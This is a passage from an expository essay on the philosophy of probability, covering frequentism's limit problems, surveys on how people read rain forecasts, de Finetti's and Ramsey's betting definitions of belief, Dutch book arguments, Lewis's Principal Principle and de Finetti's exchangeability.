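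Von Mises didn't mind this result, since he thought that probabilities belong to classes. It doesn't matter much to a life insurer either, because if 60% of the people in a large class reach 80, the insurer will pay out on about 40% before then, whoever they are. Someone deciding whether to buy the insurance has more reason to ask which class is the right one. The frequency reading doesn't answer this question, though Hájek notes that similar difficulties arguably affect the other readings of probability too.

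### Trouble with endless sequences

One problem with hypothetical frequentism is that the limit depends on the order of the results. Every second whole number is even, so the share of even numbers approaches 1/2. If the same numbers are written in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4, and so on, with three odd numbers before each even one, every number still appears, but the share of even numbers approaches 1/4. Peirce made the same point in 1903 about the numbers divisible by 3. Likewise, an infinite sequence of coin tosses that contains infinitely many heads and infinitely many tails can be rearranged to give heads any limiting frequency from 0 to 1.

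Hájek argues that order in time is not the only order that matters, using the example of a coin tossed on a train as it moves back and forth along a west-east track. The tosses can be ordered by time or by position, and the share of heads could approach a different limit in each order. Von Mises has a reasonable defence for gambling, because a gambler has to bet on the tosses in the order they happen, and a place selection leaves results out but never rearranges them. His other favourite example, a population of men of the same age, has no such natural order. The problem affects only endless sequences, since a million tosses contain the same share of heads in any order.

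Another problem is that endless sequences don't exist. A real coin would wear out, and eventually nobody would be left to toss it. Hájek doubts that there is any truth about how an endless sequence of tosses would have turned out. Even if there were, no evidence could settle it, because no finite number of tosses affects the limit. A sequence that starts with a million tosses split evenly between heads and tails could still approach a limit of 90% heads. Hájek points out that von Mises's refusal to give Mr. X a probability of death should therefore extend to a million people, or to any finite number.

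Von Mises answered the general complaint by comparing probability with geometry. Every straight line we meet is finite, but geometers use infinite lines and couldn't define parallels without them. The comparison is a fair defence of using infinite sequences in mathematics, but a weaker defence of defining probability as a limit, because a short piece of a straight line determines the direction of the whole line, while a finite run of tosses doesn't constrain the limit at all.

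Steeger (2024), in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, offers a more modest defence based on the difference between idealisations and approximations. An idealisation is a separate model that resembles the real thing, and an approximation is an inexact description of the real thing itself. Steeger accepts that Hájek's arguments are excellent reasons not to use hypothetical frequencies as idealisations, but doesn't think they are reasons to avoid using them as approximations. This seems right about much everyday practice, where a limit is a convenient stand-in for a large number. It doesn't show that probabilities are limits, though, and Steeger reports a rough consensus among philosophers of probability that frequentism fails as an account of what probabilities are.

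### A 30% chance of rain

An unstated reference class causes confusion every day in weather forecasts. In 1998 the Tulsa office of the US National Weather Service defined the probability of precipitation as the likelihood of a measurable amount falling at any given point in the forecast area during a specified period. This definition specifies the amount, the place and the period, but for a forecast of 30% it doesn't specify the set of cases in which precipitation falls 30% of the time.

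For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in public places in five cities what such a forecast means. They did the survey in the autumn of 2002 and chose cities with different experience of probability forecasts.

| City | People asked | Rain probabilities in the mass media |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | Since 1965 |
| Amsterdam | 117 | Since 1975 |
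| Berlin | 219 | Since the late 1980s |
| Milan | 203 | Only on the internet |
| Athens | 108 | None |

The participants chose the most and the least appropriate of three meanings: that it will rain tomorrow in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of the days like tomorrow. The researchers counted "days" as correct. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it as the most appropriate, and about a quarter chose "time". In the four European cities, between a fifth and a third chose "days", and "time" was the most popular answer. People there picked "days" as the least appropriate meaning more often than either of the others, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

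When people explained a 30% chance of rain tomorrow in their own words, several in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought it meant that 30 of every 100 clouds were black. A young woman in Athens came closer to the meteorologists' meaning when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrows.

People who had lived with such forecasts for a larger part of their lives were more likely to choose "days", but the correlation was only 0.2, and respondents in Amsterdam did no better than those in cities with much less exposure. Official explanations may have added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website described a chance of 10–30% as "almost none" and "almost nowhere", which could lead readers to think the percentage refers to a share of the country.

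The "time" and "region" answers both imply that it will certainly rain somewhere, unlike a forecast that allows for a dry day. The difference had little effect on behaviour, though. On average, people who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for "time" and 51% for "region".

The survey's multiple-choice question may also exaggerate the confusion. In 1980 Allan Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, and only 3% chose the "time" meaning and 3% the "area" meaning. Their other options were longer and clearer. The correct one, a 30% chance of measurable rain at any one point, was chosen by 39%, but 56% chose a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, which usually implies a lower chance at any one point. The journalist Sharon Begley's *20% chance of rain, 100% chance of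 innumeracy* describes a more recent study of 450 students, which led the psychologist Susan Joslyn to estimate that about half the population understands the forecast correctly.

The "region" answer is also sometimes close to right. If a forecaster were sure that showers would cover exactly 30% of the area but had no idea where, every point would have a 30% chance of rain. But this is a special case, and a 30% forecast doesn't generally mean that rain will cover 30% of the area.

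Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many patients thought he meant that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He meant that three to five in ten patients have such problems. When he began to put it that way, patients seemed less anxious.

The researchers recommend that forecasters state the reference class in the same way, by explaining that rain follows in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction. This is good advice, but it changes the reference class from days with similar weather, which was the survey's correct answer, to days with the same forecast. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could say "30%" every day without knowing anything about the next day's weather. That forecaster would be right under the recommended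 wording but wrong on most days under the survey's definition.

Some meteorologists have avoided choosing a class altogether. Murphy and Robert Winkler wrote in 1971 that a forecaster who gives rain a probability of 3/10 would be equally happy with three dollars for certain or ten dollars if measurable rain falls. They meant this as a statement about one particular day, not a large collection of similar days.

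## What does a probability mean as a fair betting price?

On the fair-price reading, a 30% chance of rain means only that the forecaster is indifferent in the way Murphy and Winkler described. It does not refer to a class of similar days. But the price is personal, so anyone who takes this view has to explain how to find out a person's price and why people's prices should obey the rules of probability.

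### From Huygens to de Finetti

The idea that a chance has a price is nearly as old as probability theory. In 1657 the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens published a short treatise on what a player's position in a game of chance is worth. In one example, somebody holds three shillings in one hand and seven in the other, and lets a player pick a hand. Huygens valued this choice at five shillings, because five shillings would buy the same prospects in a fair game. Two players could each put in five shillings, with the winner taking all ten and giving three back to the loser.

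Bayes based his definition of probability, published in 1763, on the value at which a claim to a prize "ought to be computed", so he assumed, as Huygens had, that there is one right price for everybody.

Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy dropped that assumption in the 1920s. Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability* in 1926, but it was not published until 1931, the year after he died. De Finetti had a complete version of his theory by April 1928 and published first, in 1930. Gillies (2000), in *The subjective theory*, says the two men worked independently. Ramsey died without knowing of de Finetti's work, and de Finetti probably read Ramsey's paper only after publishing his own best-known account in 1937.

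Ramsey wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He rejected asking people how strong their conviction felt, because we have practically no feelings about the things we believe most firmly. Few people feel much about the belief that their bread is not poisonous, though they act on it at every meal. Ramsey concluded that the strength of a belief is, roughly, how far a person is prepared to act on it, and a bet is an action whose stakes and odds are numbers. He thought everyday actions were bets too. Anyone who goes to the station is betting that a train will run, and would otherwise stay at home.

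### De Finetti's definition

De Finetti defines a person's probability for an event *E* as the rate *p* they would name if they had to be ready to exchange a sum *S*, received only if *E* happens, for a guaranteed sum *pS*. *S* can be any amount, positive or negative.

If *S* is £1 and *p* is 0.2, the person considers a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens equal in value to 20p in cash. If *S* is negative, the person is the seller. When *S* is −£1, for example, they would accept 20p in return for owing £1 if the event happens. A person who trades at the rate *p* gains *S* − *pS* if the event happens and loses *pS* if it doesn't. With *p* still at 0.2, the two sides of a bet at 4 to 1 against are an *S* of £5, which gives a gain of £4 or a loss of £1, and an *S* of −£5, which gives a loss of £4 or a gain of £1.

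The person must use the same rate for buying and selling, whatever the size of the prize. De Finetti also assumed that the person has to name a rate, so they cannot decline to bet.

### Why the price is an honest one

The definition allows either sign for *S* because people who know which side they will be on quote different prices depending on the side. Gillies gives the example of a share dealer asked what 100 BP shares are worth, who has a reason to name a low figure if the customer wants to sell and a high one if the customer wants to buy. If the dealer doesn't know which, he does best to name the figure he believes. In the betting version, a psychologist asks for the rate first and chooses the size and sign of *S* afterwards.

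Suppose you think Harbour Light has a 20% chance and you quote 26p for the £1 ticket. If the psychologist makes you buy at that price, you expect to lose 6p on average. If you quote 15p and she makes you sell, you expect to lose 5p on average. You expect to lose nothing whether you buy or sell only if you quote 20p.

This protects against shading the price only if you have no idea which side the other person will take. Suppose you know that the psychologist thinks Harbour Light has a 50% chance. You could quote 45p, expecting her to buy, and make an average profit of 25p on a ticket you think is worth 20p. De Finetti came to see this as a serious fault. He worried that having an opponent turns the measurement into a game in which people have reasons to hide their real opinions, as Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*.

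His later method therefore had no opponent. It was a variant of the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, in which a person states a number *q* and pays a penalty that depends on the result. In the simplest form the penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the event happens and *q*² if it doesn't. For somebody who believes the chance is *p*, the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

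The second term doesn't depend on what the person says, and the first is smallest, at zero, when *q* equals *p*. The person therefore minimizes their expected penalty by stating their own belief, whatever they guess others think. Someone who believes 20% expects a penalty of 0.16 if they say 20% and 0.2225 if they say 45%.

Berkovitz takes this change of method as evidence that de Finetti never meant the bet as a strict definition, even though he called it one, since finding a better way to measure something does not change what it is. If a probability were simply the price somebody quoted, that person would have no separate opinion to hide, and de Finetti's worry would make no sense. Berkovitz therefore thinks that the bet measures an opinion that exists independently of it. This seems the better way to understand the fair-price reading in general, because it allows the price to measure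 an opinion well in some circumstances and poorly in others.

### A Dutch book

So far, someone can name any rates they like, but Ramsey and de Finetti both noticed that some sets of rates let an opponent win for certain.

Suppose someone prices three tickets on a football match, each paying £1 if it wins. They price a home win at 30p, a draw at 40p, and "the home side will avoid defeat" at 60p. Each price looks reasonable alone. An opponent sells them the first two tickets for 70p and buys the third from them for 60p.

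| | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys "home win" for 30p | +70p | −30p | −30p |
| Buys "draw" for 40p | −40p | +60p | −40p |
| Sells "home side avoids defeat" for 60p | −40p | −40p | +60p |
| Total | −10p | −10p | −10p |

The person loses 10p whatever happens. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the person's own prices but together lose money for certain. If the person had priced the third ticket at 80p, the opponent would have sold them that ticket and bought the other two, and the person would again have lost 10p. Only 70p, the price the addition rule requires, avoids a certain loss.

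The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives even simpler ways to guarantee a loss for someone who breaks the other rules. Someone who prices a ticket on something certain at 95p will sell it for 95p and have to pay out £1. Someone who prices it at £1.05 will buy it for £1.05 and get only £1 back. Someone who gives a ticket a negative price will pay an opponent to take it, and may then have to pay out the prize as well.

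The probabilities implied by a bookmaker's odds add up to more than 100%, which also breaks the rules, but customers can't use this to guarantee a profit. In the three-horse race with implied probabilities of 60%, 50% and 20%, a customer who bought a ticket on each horse, each paying £1 if that horse won, would spend £1.30 and get back £1, losing 30p. To guarantee a profit, customers would have to sell these tickets to the bookmaker at the same prices, and the bookmaker doesn't buy tickets.

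The rule for multiplying probabilities also follows from bets that are void if some condition isn't met. Ramsey noted that people often made such bets in the eighteenth century. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of soft ground on Saturday, and would price a ticket on Harbour Light at 30p if the bet is void unless the ground is soft. They should then put the chance of soft ground and a win for Harbour Light at 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. If they price a ticket on both happening at 18p, an opponent can arrange three bets that together guarantee them a loss.

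| | Soft, she wins | Soft, she loses | Not soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys £1 ticket on "soft ground and she wins" for 18p | +82p | −18p | −18p |
| Sells £1 ticket on her, void unless soft, for 30p | −70p | +30p | 0 |
| Sells 30p ticket on soft ground for 15p | −15p | −15p | +15p |
| Total | −3p | −3p | −3p |

The sure loss is the difference between 18p and 15p. With a price below 15p, the opponent would reverse all three bets.

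### The theorem and its converse

The Dutch book theorem generalises these examples. If a person's prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices will lose them money whatever happens. De Finetti called such prices incoherent.

In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse theorem, which is that if a person's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices is certain to lose. Without this result, the Dutch book theorem would give little reason to follow the rules, since people who obeyed them might be open to Dutch books too.

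Gillies gives a short proof that coherent prices cannot guarantee an opponent a profit when exactly one of the listed outcomes must happen. For example, coherent prices of 30p for a home win, 40p for a draw and 30p for an away win can be treated as probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. Buying or selling any ticket at these prices then has an expected profit of zero, and so does any combination of these trades. If the opponent made a profit in all three cases, their expected profit would be positive, so there must be at least one case in which they make no profit.

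Both theorems concern a finite number of bets. Mathematicians usually assume that the addition rule also holds for an endless list of outcomes, which rules out a lottery in which every whole number is equally likely to win. If each number has probability zero, the total is zero, and if each has the same probability above zero, the total is infinite. De Finetti thought such a lottery made sense and that a person only ever makes finitely many bets, so he accepted the addition rule only for finite lists.

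### What the argument shows about rational belief

Ramsey and de Finetti took these results to show that a reasonable person's degrees of belief must obey the rules of probability. Justifying the step from prices to beliefs is harder than proving the theorems.

People with incoherent prices may never lose money, because they can refuse to bet or may never meet anyone clever enough to exploit them. They might even gain, since an opponent who took the other side of all three football bets would hand them 10p for certain. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and points out that if a possible sure loss is a reason to obey the rules, a possible sure gain seems an equally good reason to break them. He answers this by supposing that people accept bets at prices better than their own as well as at their own prices. Then a coherent person can also make a sure gain, by buying a home win, a draw and an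 away win from someone who offers all three for 25p each, but only an incoherent person can be led into a sure loss.

A more convincing argument is that the loss is a symptom of something wrong with the prices. Ramsey wrote that the choices of a person who broke the rules would depend on the precise form of the offer, "which would be absurd". The football tickets are like Jeffrey's tickets on the sages. The person values the same goods at 70p under one description and 60p under another, which is inconsistent even if no one takes advantage of it.

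This version of the argument still relies on several assumptions. One is that two bets that are each acceptable are also acceptable together. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home might risk two dollars on either of two bets, but not take both. Another assumption is part of the idea of a fair price. When we calculate that a bet at a price of *q* has an expected value of zero, we weight the loss by 1 − *q*, which already assumes that a person who believes something to degree *q* disbelieves it to degree 1 − *q*. The philosopher Brian Hedden has pointed out that this is part of what the argument was meant to prove.

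The demand for coherence is also too strict in mathematics and logic, because the rules of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. Someone who is 80% confident of Fermat's Last Theorem, and has never heard that it was proved, therefore has incoherent beliefs. Yet 80% may be sensible given what that person knows, and more sensible than being certain without grounds.

Christensen (2001), in *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism*, raises a more general doubt about the Dutch book argument. It connects beliefs to preferences, but preferences may have nothing to do with whether a belief is a good one. A monk who had opinions about everything and wanted nothing would have no betting prices, but it would be strange to say that he therefore had no degrees of belief.

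The argument therefore seems to establish a narrower conclusion than Ramsey and de Finetti hoped. If someone values bets by their average payment, using degrees of belief that break the rules of probability, their valuations will be inconsistent. That is still a good reason for anyone who sets prices or makes decisions under uncertainty to check that their probabilities follow these rules.

The argument puts almost no limit on the individual prices. The visitor who prices Harbour Light at 10p and the stable hand who prices her at 30p can both be coherent, as can someone who prices her at 99p and all her rivals at 1p in total. No opponent could be certain of making money from that person, although most would want to bet against those prices. Critics of de Finetti often conclude that on his view any coherent opinion is as good as another, but Berkovitz argues that this is a misreading, since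 de Finetti also expected people to reason carefully from all the information they had. Ramsey thought that a good degree of belief should match a frequency.

### When the price is a poor measure of belief

Money is worth less to people the more of it they have, so a price in pounds can misrepresent a belief. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of a person's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. Suppose a person with such tastes has £1,000, and somebody offers them a 50% chance of winning another £1,000. If they pay *c* for it, they end up with either £2,000 − *c* or £1,000 − *c*. They are indifferent when the average of the logarithms of these two amounts equals the logarithm of £1,000, which means that

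(2,000 − *c*)(1,000 − *c*) = 1,000².

The solution is *c* = £382, so de Finetti's definition would give this person a probability of 38%, although they are quite sure that the chance is 50%. The lowest price at which they would sell the same ticket is £618, or 62%. So there is no single rate at which they would both buy and sell, and neither figure matches their belief.

With a £10 prize, the difficulty almost disappears. The same person would buy the ticket for about £4.99 or sell it for about £5.01. De Finetti therefore wanted the prizes to be small. But few people will think hard about the weather in Newcastle for a 10p ticket, a drawback Ramsey had already called the "reluctance to bother about trifles".

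Gillies thinks there is usually a stake large enough to make a person think but too small to hurt them, especially if the person is willing to help with the experiment. De Finetti's own practice supports this view. He used to collect betting rates on Italian football matches from his students, and he invited the porter to join in. The porter nearly always did best because he knew the most about football.

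Small prizes also limit how precisely a price can measure a probability. If a person prices £1 tickets to the nearest penny, a ticket that pays out if a fair coin lands heads eight times in a row, which has a probability of 0.39%, is priced at zero, the same as a ticket on an impossible event.

Someone who thinks a ticket on Harbour Light is worth 20p might buy one for 22p, or sell one for 18p, because they enjoy betting. Someone who disapproves of gambling might refuse to buy at any price and still have a definite opinion about the race.

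An event can also change what the prize is worth. In August 1999, when there was a total eclipse of the sun in Britain, a man placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. No price for that bet could show how likely he thought this was, because he could not have spent the winnings. Insurance is a more ordinary example. A couple who think their house has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down may pay £300 for a policy that would pay £200,000, although it is worth £200 on average. Their price corresponds to a probability of 0.15% rather than 0.1% because they would need the money much more after a fire, not because they overestimate the chance of one.

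Sometimes a bet affects the event itself. A person who stakes a large sum on sleeping well tonight may lie awake worrying about it. Ramsey saw that offering a bet could change the opinion it was supposed to measure.

Other claims can never be settled. Observations can show that a scientific law covering every particle at all times is false, but no number of them can prove it true. A ticket on such a law would never pay out, so it would be foolish to give anything for it, however confident one was. Gillies, who otherwise defends betting as a measure of belief, makes an exception for laws of this kind. De Finetti instead accepted that claims nobody can check have no probability. Berkovitz explains his reasoning: a bet on such a claim is never settled, so nobody ever loses, and nothing distinguishes coherent prices from incoherent ones. De Finetti did count claims as checkable if they could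 be checked only in theory. His position is consistent, but many people think some laws of nature are more probable than others, and would not agree that this is nonsense.

### Ramsey's measurement of belief from preferences

One way to deal with the falling value of each extra dollar is to price tickets whose prizes are in utility, a measure of how much a person values an outcome. A 50% chance of ten units of utility is by definition worth five units, however rich or poor the person is. But economists usually measure utility by offering gambles with known chances, and using utility to measure belief is circular if measuring utility already relies on belief.

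Ramsey found a way out, which Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, reconstructs step by step. He began by looking for a claim that a person believes to a degree of exactly one half. Suppose the person prefers outcome *A* to outcome *B*, and can choose between two gambles:

*A* if the claim is true, *B* if it is false;

*B* if the claim is true, *A* if it is false.

If the person thought the claim more likely true than false, they would choose the first gamble. If they thought it more likely false, they would choose the second. If they don't mind which they get, their degree of belief is one half. This test uses only the person's choices.

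With such a claim, it is possible to compare differences in value. Suppose the claim is that a coin will land heads, and the person is indifferent between "*W* if heads, *Z* if tails" and "*X* if heads, *Y* if tails". Writing *u* for utility,

½*u*(*W*) + ½*u*(*Z*) = ½*u*(*X*) + ½*u*(*Y*).

The halves cancel, and rearranging gives *u*(*W*) − *u*(*X*) = *u*(*Y*) − *u*(*Z*). So the person values the improvement from *X* to *W* exactly as much as the improvement from *Z* to *Y*.

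The person with logarithmic tastes is equally happy with a total wealth of £2,000 for certain or a coin toss that leaves them with £4,000 on heads and £1,000 on tails. The step from £1,000 to £2,000 is therefore worth as much to them as the step from £2,000 to £4,000, and a similar test shows that the step from £4,000 to £8,000 is worth the same. We can give these four amounts utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

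The last step is to measure a belief. If the person is indifferent between *A* for certain and a gamble that gives *B* if some claim is true and *C* if it is false, their degree of belief in the claim is

[*u*(*A*) − *u*(*C*)] / [*u*(*B*) − *u*(*C*)].

Suppose they don't mind whether they have £2,000 for certain, or £8,000 if their party wins the election and £1,000 if it loses. Using utilities, their degree of belief that it will win is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0), or one third. Using pounds instead would give 1,000/7,000, or 14%. In the earlier example of the £382 ticket, the person's present £1,000 is halfway in utility between the £618 and the £1,618 they might end up with, so Ramsey's formula gives the correct 50%.

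An election is a tricky example, however, because the person may care who wins, and that preference would affect which gamble they choose. Ramsey therefore required the half-believed claim to be "ethically neutral", meaning that the person doesn't care, for its own sake, whether it is true. A claim about a coin toss seems to be ethically neutral for most people. But Elliott thinks there are good reasons to suppose that no claim fits the definition exactly, and he proves new versions of Ramsey's result that don't require ethical neutrality.

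Ramsey's gambles were also far-fetched, because their outcomes were whole possible courses of the world. He imagined an experimenter with "the power of the Almighty" who could convince people that these were on offer. Richard Jeffrey objected that anyone who came to believe this would also have changed their mind about many other things. The economist and philosopher Richard Bradley replied that the experimenter could just ask people to choose as if the options were real. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley regards Ramsey's solution to the problem of measuring belief as in many ways unsurpassed. Gillies, however, doubts that anybody can compare the value of an hour's swimming with that of an hour's reading, and thinks that a £1 bet on tomorrow's rain is a more realistic way to measure belief than a ranking of possible worlds.

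The method assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. Ramsey knew that psychologists had given up this theory, but he thought it close enough to the truth for deliberate choices, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although false. Three years later, in his short note *Probability and Partial Belief* (1929), he treated the rules of probability as a condition of consistency for someone who acts to maximise expected utility, and no longer presented the theory of belief as psychology.

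Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey later derived beliefs and utilities from preferences in similar ways. If a person's preferences satisfy certain conditions, degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability can explain them. Critics reply that degrees of belief that break those rules can explain the same preferences if we also change how beliefs and utilities combine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on interpretations of probability lists this among the standing objections. So the method shows that a consistent person's beliefs can be described as probabilities, but not that this is the only possible description.

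### A price judged fair without betting

The philosophers Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed a simpler remedy. They define a person's degree of belief as the price at which the person judges that a bet would give neither side an advantage, whether or not they would ever make it. A Methodist who would never gamble can still judge that 20p is a fair price for a ticket on Harbour Light. Because no bet has to be made, the person's judgement need not be affected by worry about losing or a wish to mislead an opponent.

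This fits the way most people use the idea. You could reasonably ask a forecaster who says "30%" which side of a bet at 50% looks better, even though the forecaster isn't offering to trade. Howson and Urbach use the Dutch book theorem differently. If a set of prices guarantees a loss to one side, the prices can't all be fair, so a person with incoherent beliefs judges at least one unfair bet to be fair.

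Their account does not fit every belief. If you are shown a very long number and have no idea whether it is prime, your confidence that it is might well be 50%. But you know that a ticket paying £1 if the number is prime is worth either £1 or nothing, and that anyone who does the calculation can tell which. So you know that 50p is not the fair price, even though it matches your confidence. The account also still needs a notion of value, since a bet is fair only if what one side may gain balances what it may lose. With a prize of £1,000 the old problem returns, because a price of £500 that gives no advantage in money still puts someone who can't afford to lose it at a disadvantage.

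### Two prices instead of one

De Finetti's definition requires a single price, but most people asked about an unfamiliar event would buy at one price and sell only at a higher one. Some of this gap arises because each extra pound is worth less to a person than the last, as with the £382 and £618. Some of it may come from having no precise opinion about how likely the event is.

If you had to name one price, you might say 50p for heads on a coin you have tossed thousands of times. You might also say 50p for either candidate in an election where you know nothing about the country and have never heard of the two candidates. But you might buy a ticket on heads at 49p and sell one at 51p, and not want to trade on the election at any price between 30p and 70p, a difference that a single price cannot show.

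Some theorists therefore represent a belief as an interval. The lower end is the highest price at which the person would buy the ticket, and the upper end is the lowest price at which they would sell it. The interval would be 30% to 70% for the election and 49% to 51% for the coin. De Finetti's fair price is the special case in which the two ends are equal.

People who give an interval of prices can still fall victim to a Dutch book, although it takes a larger mistake. Suppose the person who priced the football match would buy a home win at up to 28p and a draw at up to 38p, and would sell "the home side avoids defeat" for 62p or more. An opponent could sell them the first two tickets for 66p in total, buy the third for 62p, and be certain to make 4p. If their minimum selling price for the third ticket were 66p or more, these bets would no longer guarantee them a loss. To avoid this Dutch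 book, the buying prices of the two separate tickets must add up to no more than the selling price of the combined one.

Intervals record vague opinions more honestly, and people who use them don't have to pretend they would trade at a price they have just made up. But intervals are less helpful for making decisions. Suppose somebody offers you a ticket on one of the unknown candidates at 40p. This is inside your interval, so you may refuse. An hour later they offer you a ticket on the other candidate at 40p, and you may refuse that too. You would then have turned down two tickets that together cost 80p and were certain to pay £1, while someone with a single price of 50p would have bought both.

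## When must the frequency and the fair price be the same number?

Two tickets that are certain to pay £1 between them are worth £1 together, even if you know nothing about the two candidates. The same reasoning connects prices with frequencies when there are a thousand tickets.

Suppose you buy a £1 ticket at a price *p* on each of many events, and a share *f* of the events happen. Each ticket costs *p* and pays *f* on average, so you gain *f* − *p* per ticket and the seller loses the same amount. If you pay 20p for each of 1,000 tickets and 230 of them win, you spend £200, collect £230 and gain 3p per ticket. 23p is the only price at which neither side would have gained. But you can calculate that price only after the events, and you have to name one beforehand.

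Sometimes you know in advance what share of bets will pay. If exactly 200 of the 1,000 tickets in a raffle pay £1, the whole set is worth £200. Someone whose prices averaged 25p would pay £250 for the set and be certain to lose £50, and someone whose prices averaged 15p would sell it for £150 and also lose £50. To avoid a Dutch book, the prices must average 20p. If you also have no reason to prefer one ticket to another, each must be priced at 20p, so the fair price per £1 of prize equals the frequency of winning tickets, 0.2.

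If you don't know how many tickets will win, coherence requires the average of your prices to equal the share you expect to win. But your expectation can still be wrong. Someone who prices 1,000 tickets at 60p each and buys them all may be coherent, but will lose £400 if only 200 pay out £1. There are four well-known arguments that a sensible person's prices should match the real frequency, and each needs its own assumptions.

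### Ramsey's repeated action

Ramsey defined a belief of degree *m*/*n* as one that leads to the action that would be best if you repeated it *n* times and the belief were true in *m* of them.

In Ramsey's example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and can see somebody across the fields to ask. Suppose the wrong road wastes an hour, and the traveller comes to ten such crossroads and guesses right at eight. Without asking, the traveller loses 120 minutes. Asking every time takes ten times the length of the walk, so it saves time if the walk takes less than 12 minutes. A traveller who is 80% confident at a single crossroads should set the same limit, because a 20% risk of losing 60 minutes is an average loss of 12 minutes. If the traveller were only 50% confident, the limit would be 30 minutes. With walks of 20 minutes, that traveller would spend 200 minutes over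 the ten crossroads to save 120.

The repetitions in this definition are imaginary, so it doesn't connect beliefs with actual events. Ramsey made that connection by asking which habits of forming opinions are good. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a person habitually infers that a toadstool is unwholesome because it is yellow. The best degree of belief for this habit to produce is the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

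This assumes that the person treats all yellow toadstools alike, and that gains and losses add up across toadstools, which isn't true if a mistake is fatal. The habit also determines the reference class. If the person learns to notice spots, and spotted yellow toadstools are more often unwholesome than plain ones, the person will do better with a separate habit for each kind.

### Lewis's Principal Principle

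The most widely discussed rule of this kind comes from Lewis's *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, which introduces it with a questionnaire. If you are sure that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads at noon today, how confident should you be that it will? Lewis's answer is "50%, of course".

Lewis then supposed that you learn that the coin's weight is off-centre, that it has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses, and that thousands of tosses of similar coins gave about 90% heads. If you are still sure that the chance is 50%, your confidence in heads should stay at 50%, because this evidence is relevant to the result only as evidence about the chance. Lewis accepted that you would probably be unreasonable to remain so sure. He thought it still made sense to ask what you should then expect, just as a moral code that forbids robbery can add that robbers should rob only the rich.

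Under Lewis's rule, which he called the Principal Principle, if you are certain that the chance of an event is *x*, you should believe to degree *x* that it will happen. The rule doesn't apply if you already have news of the result, which Lewis called inadmissible evidence. If a reliable witness tells you in the afternoon that the coin landed heads, you should be nearly certain that it did, although the chance of heads just before noon was 50%. The same exception applies to frequencies, since 20p is the right price for a ticket in the raffle only until you see the list of winners.

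People are seldom certain of a chance. Lewis's last question concerned someone who gives 27% confidence to the chance of heads being 50%, 22% to its being 35%, and 51% to its being 80%. This person's confidence in heads should be

0.27 × 50% + 0.22 × 35% + 0.51 × 80% = 62%.

Chances also change over time. In another of his examples, you enter a labyrinth at 11:00, toss a coin to choose each turning, and have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By 11:30 you have strayed and the chance has fallen to 26%. By 11:45 it has risen to 78%, and at 11:49 you arrive. Someone who followed your progress would be right to price a ticket on your success at 42p, 26p, 78p and then £1.

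Lewis distinguished chance from frequency, pointing out that a series of tosses with the same chance of heads could produce any frequency of heads. The law of large numbers links the two. If you are sure that each of 10,000 independent tosses has a 50% chance of heads, you should be 96% confident that the share of heads will be from 49% to 51%. That 96% is a degree of belief, so explaining it doesn't lead to the endless regress that arises on the frequency reading.

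This argument's weakness is that it assumes chances exist. Lewis admitted that philosophers may find them troublesome, but thought this was no reason to deny that they exist.

### De Finetti's exchangeability

De Finetti thought he could explain, without assuming that chances exist, why people learn from frequencies. According to Cifarelli and Regazzini's *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics* (1996), he developed the idea in his early twenties at the national statistics institute in Rome. Its president, Corrado Gini, held a version of finite frequentism.

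You treat a series of results as exchangeable if your price for any sequence depends only on how many successes it contains, not on their order. For three tosses of a coin, you put the same price on "heads, heads, tails", "heads, tails, heads" and "tails, heads, heads". You can judge a series exchangeable without any idea how often the coin lands heads.

De Finetti proved that exchangeable beliefs about an endless series are mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments, as Poirier (2010) summarises the theorem in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*. So even if you don't believe that the coin has a fixed chance of heads, your prices are the same as those of somebody who thinks it has one, doesn't know its value, and spreads their confidence over the possible values, as in Lewis's 62% example.

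If you have such a mixture, the results you see will change your prices. Suppose Lewis's doubtful person sees seven heads in ten tosses. By Bayes' rule, their confidence that the chance is 80% rises from 51% to 74%, and their price for heads rises from 62p to 72p.

A simpler starting point is an even prior, which treats every possible chance from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. To see what price this gives, throw a marker at random onto a line, so that its position stands for the unknown chance. Then throw *m* balls at random onto the same line, and count a success for each ball that lands to the left of the marker. The marker and the balls divide the line into *m* + 2 gaps, and the next ball is equally likely to land in any of them. If *r* balls are to the left of the marker, there are *r* + 1 gaps on that side, so the probability of another success is

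(*r* + 1) / (*m* + 2).

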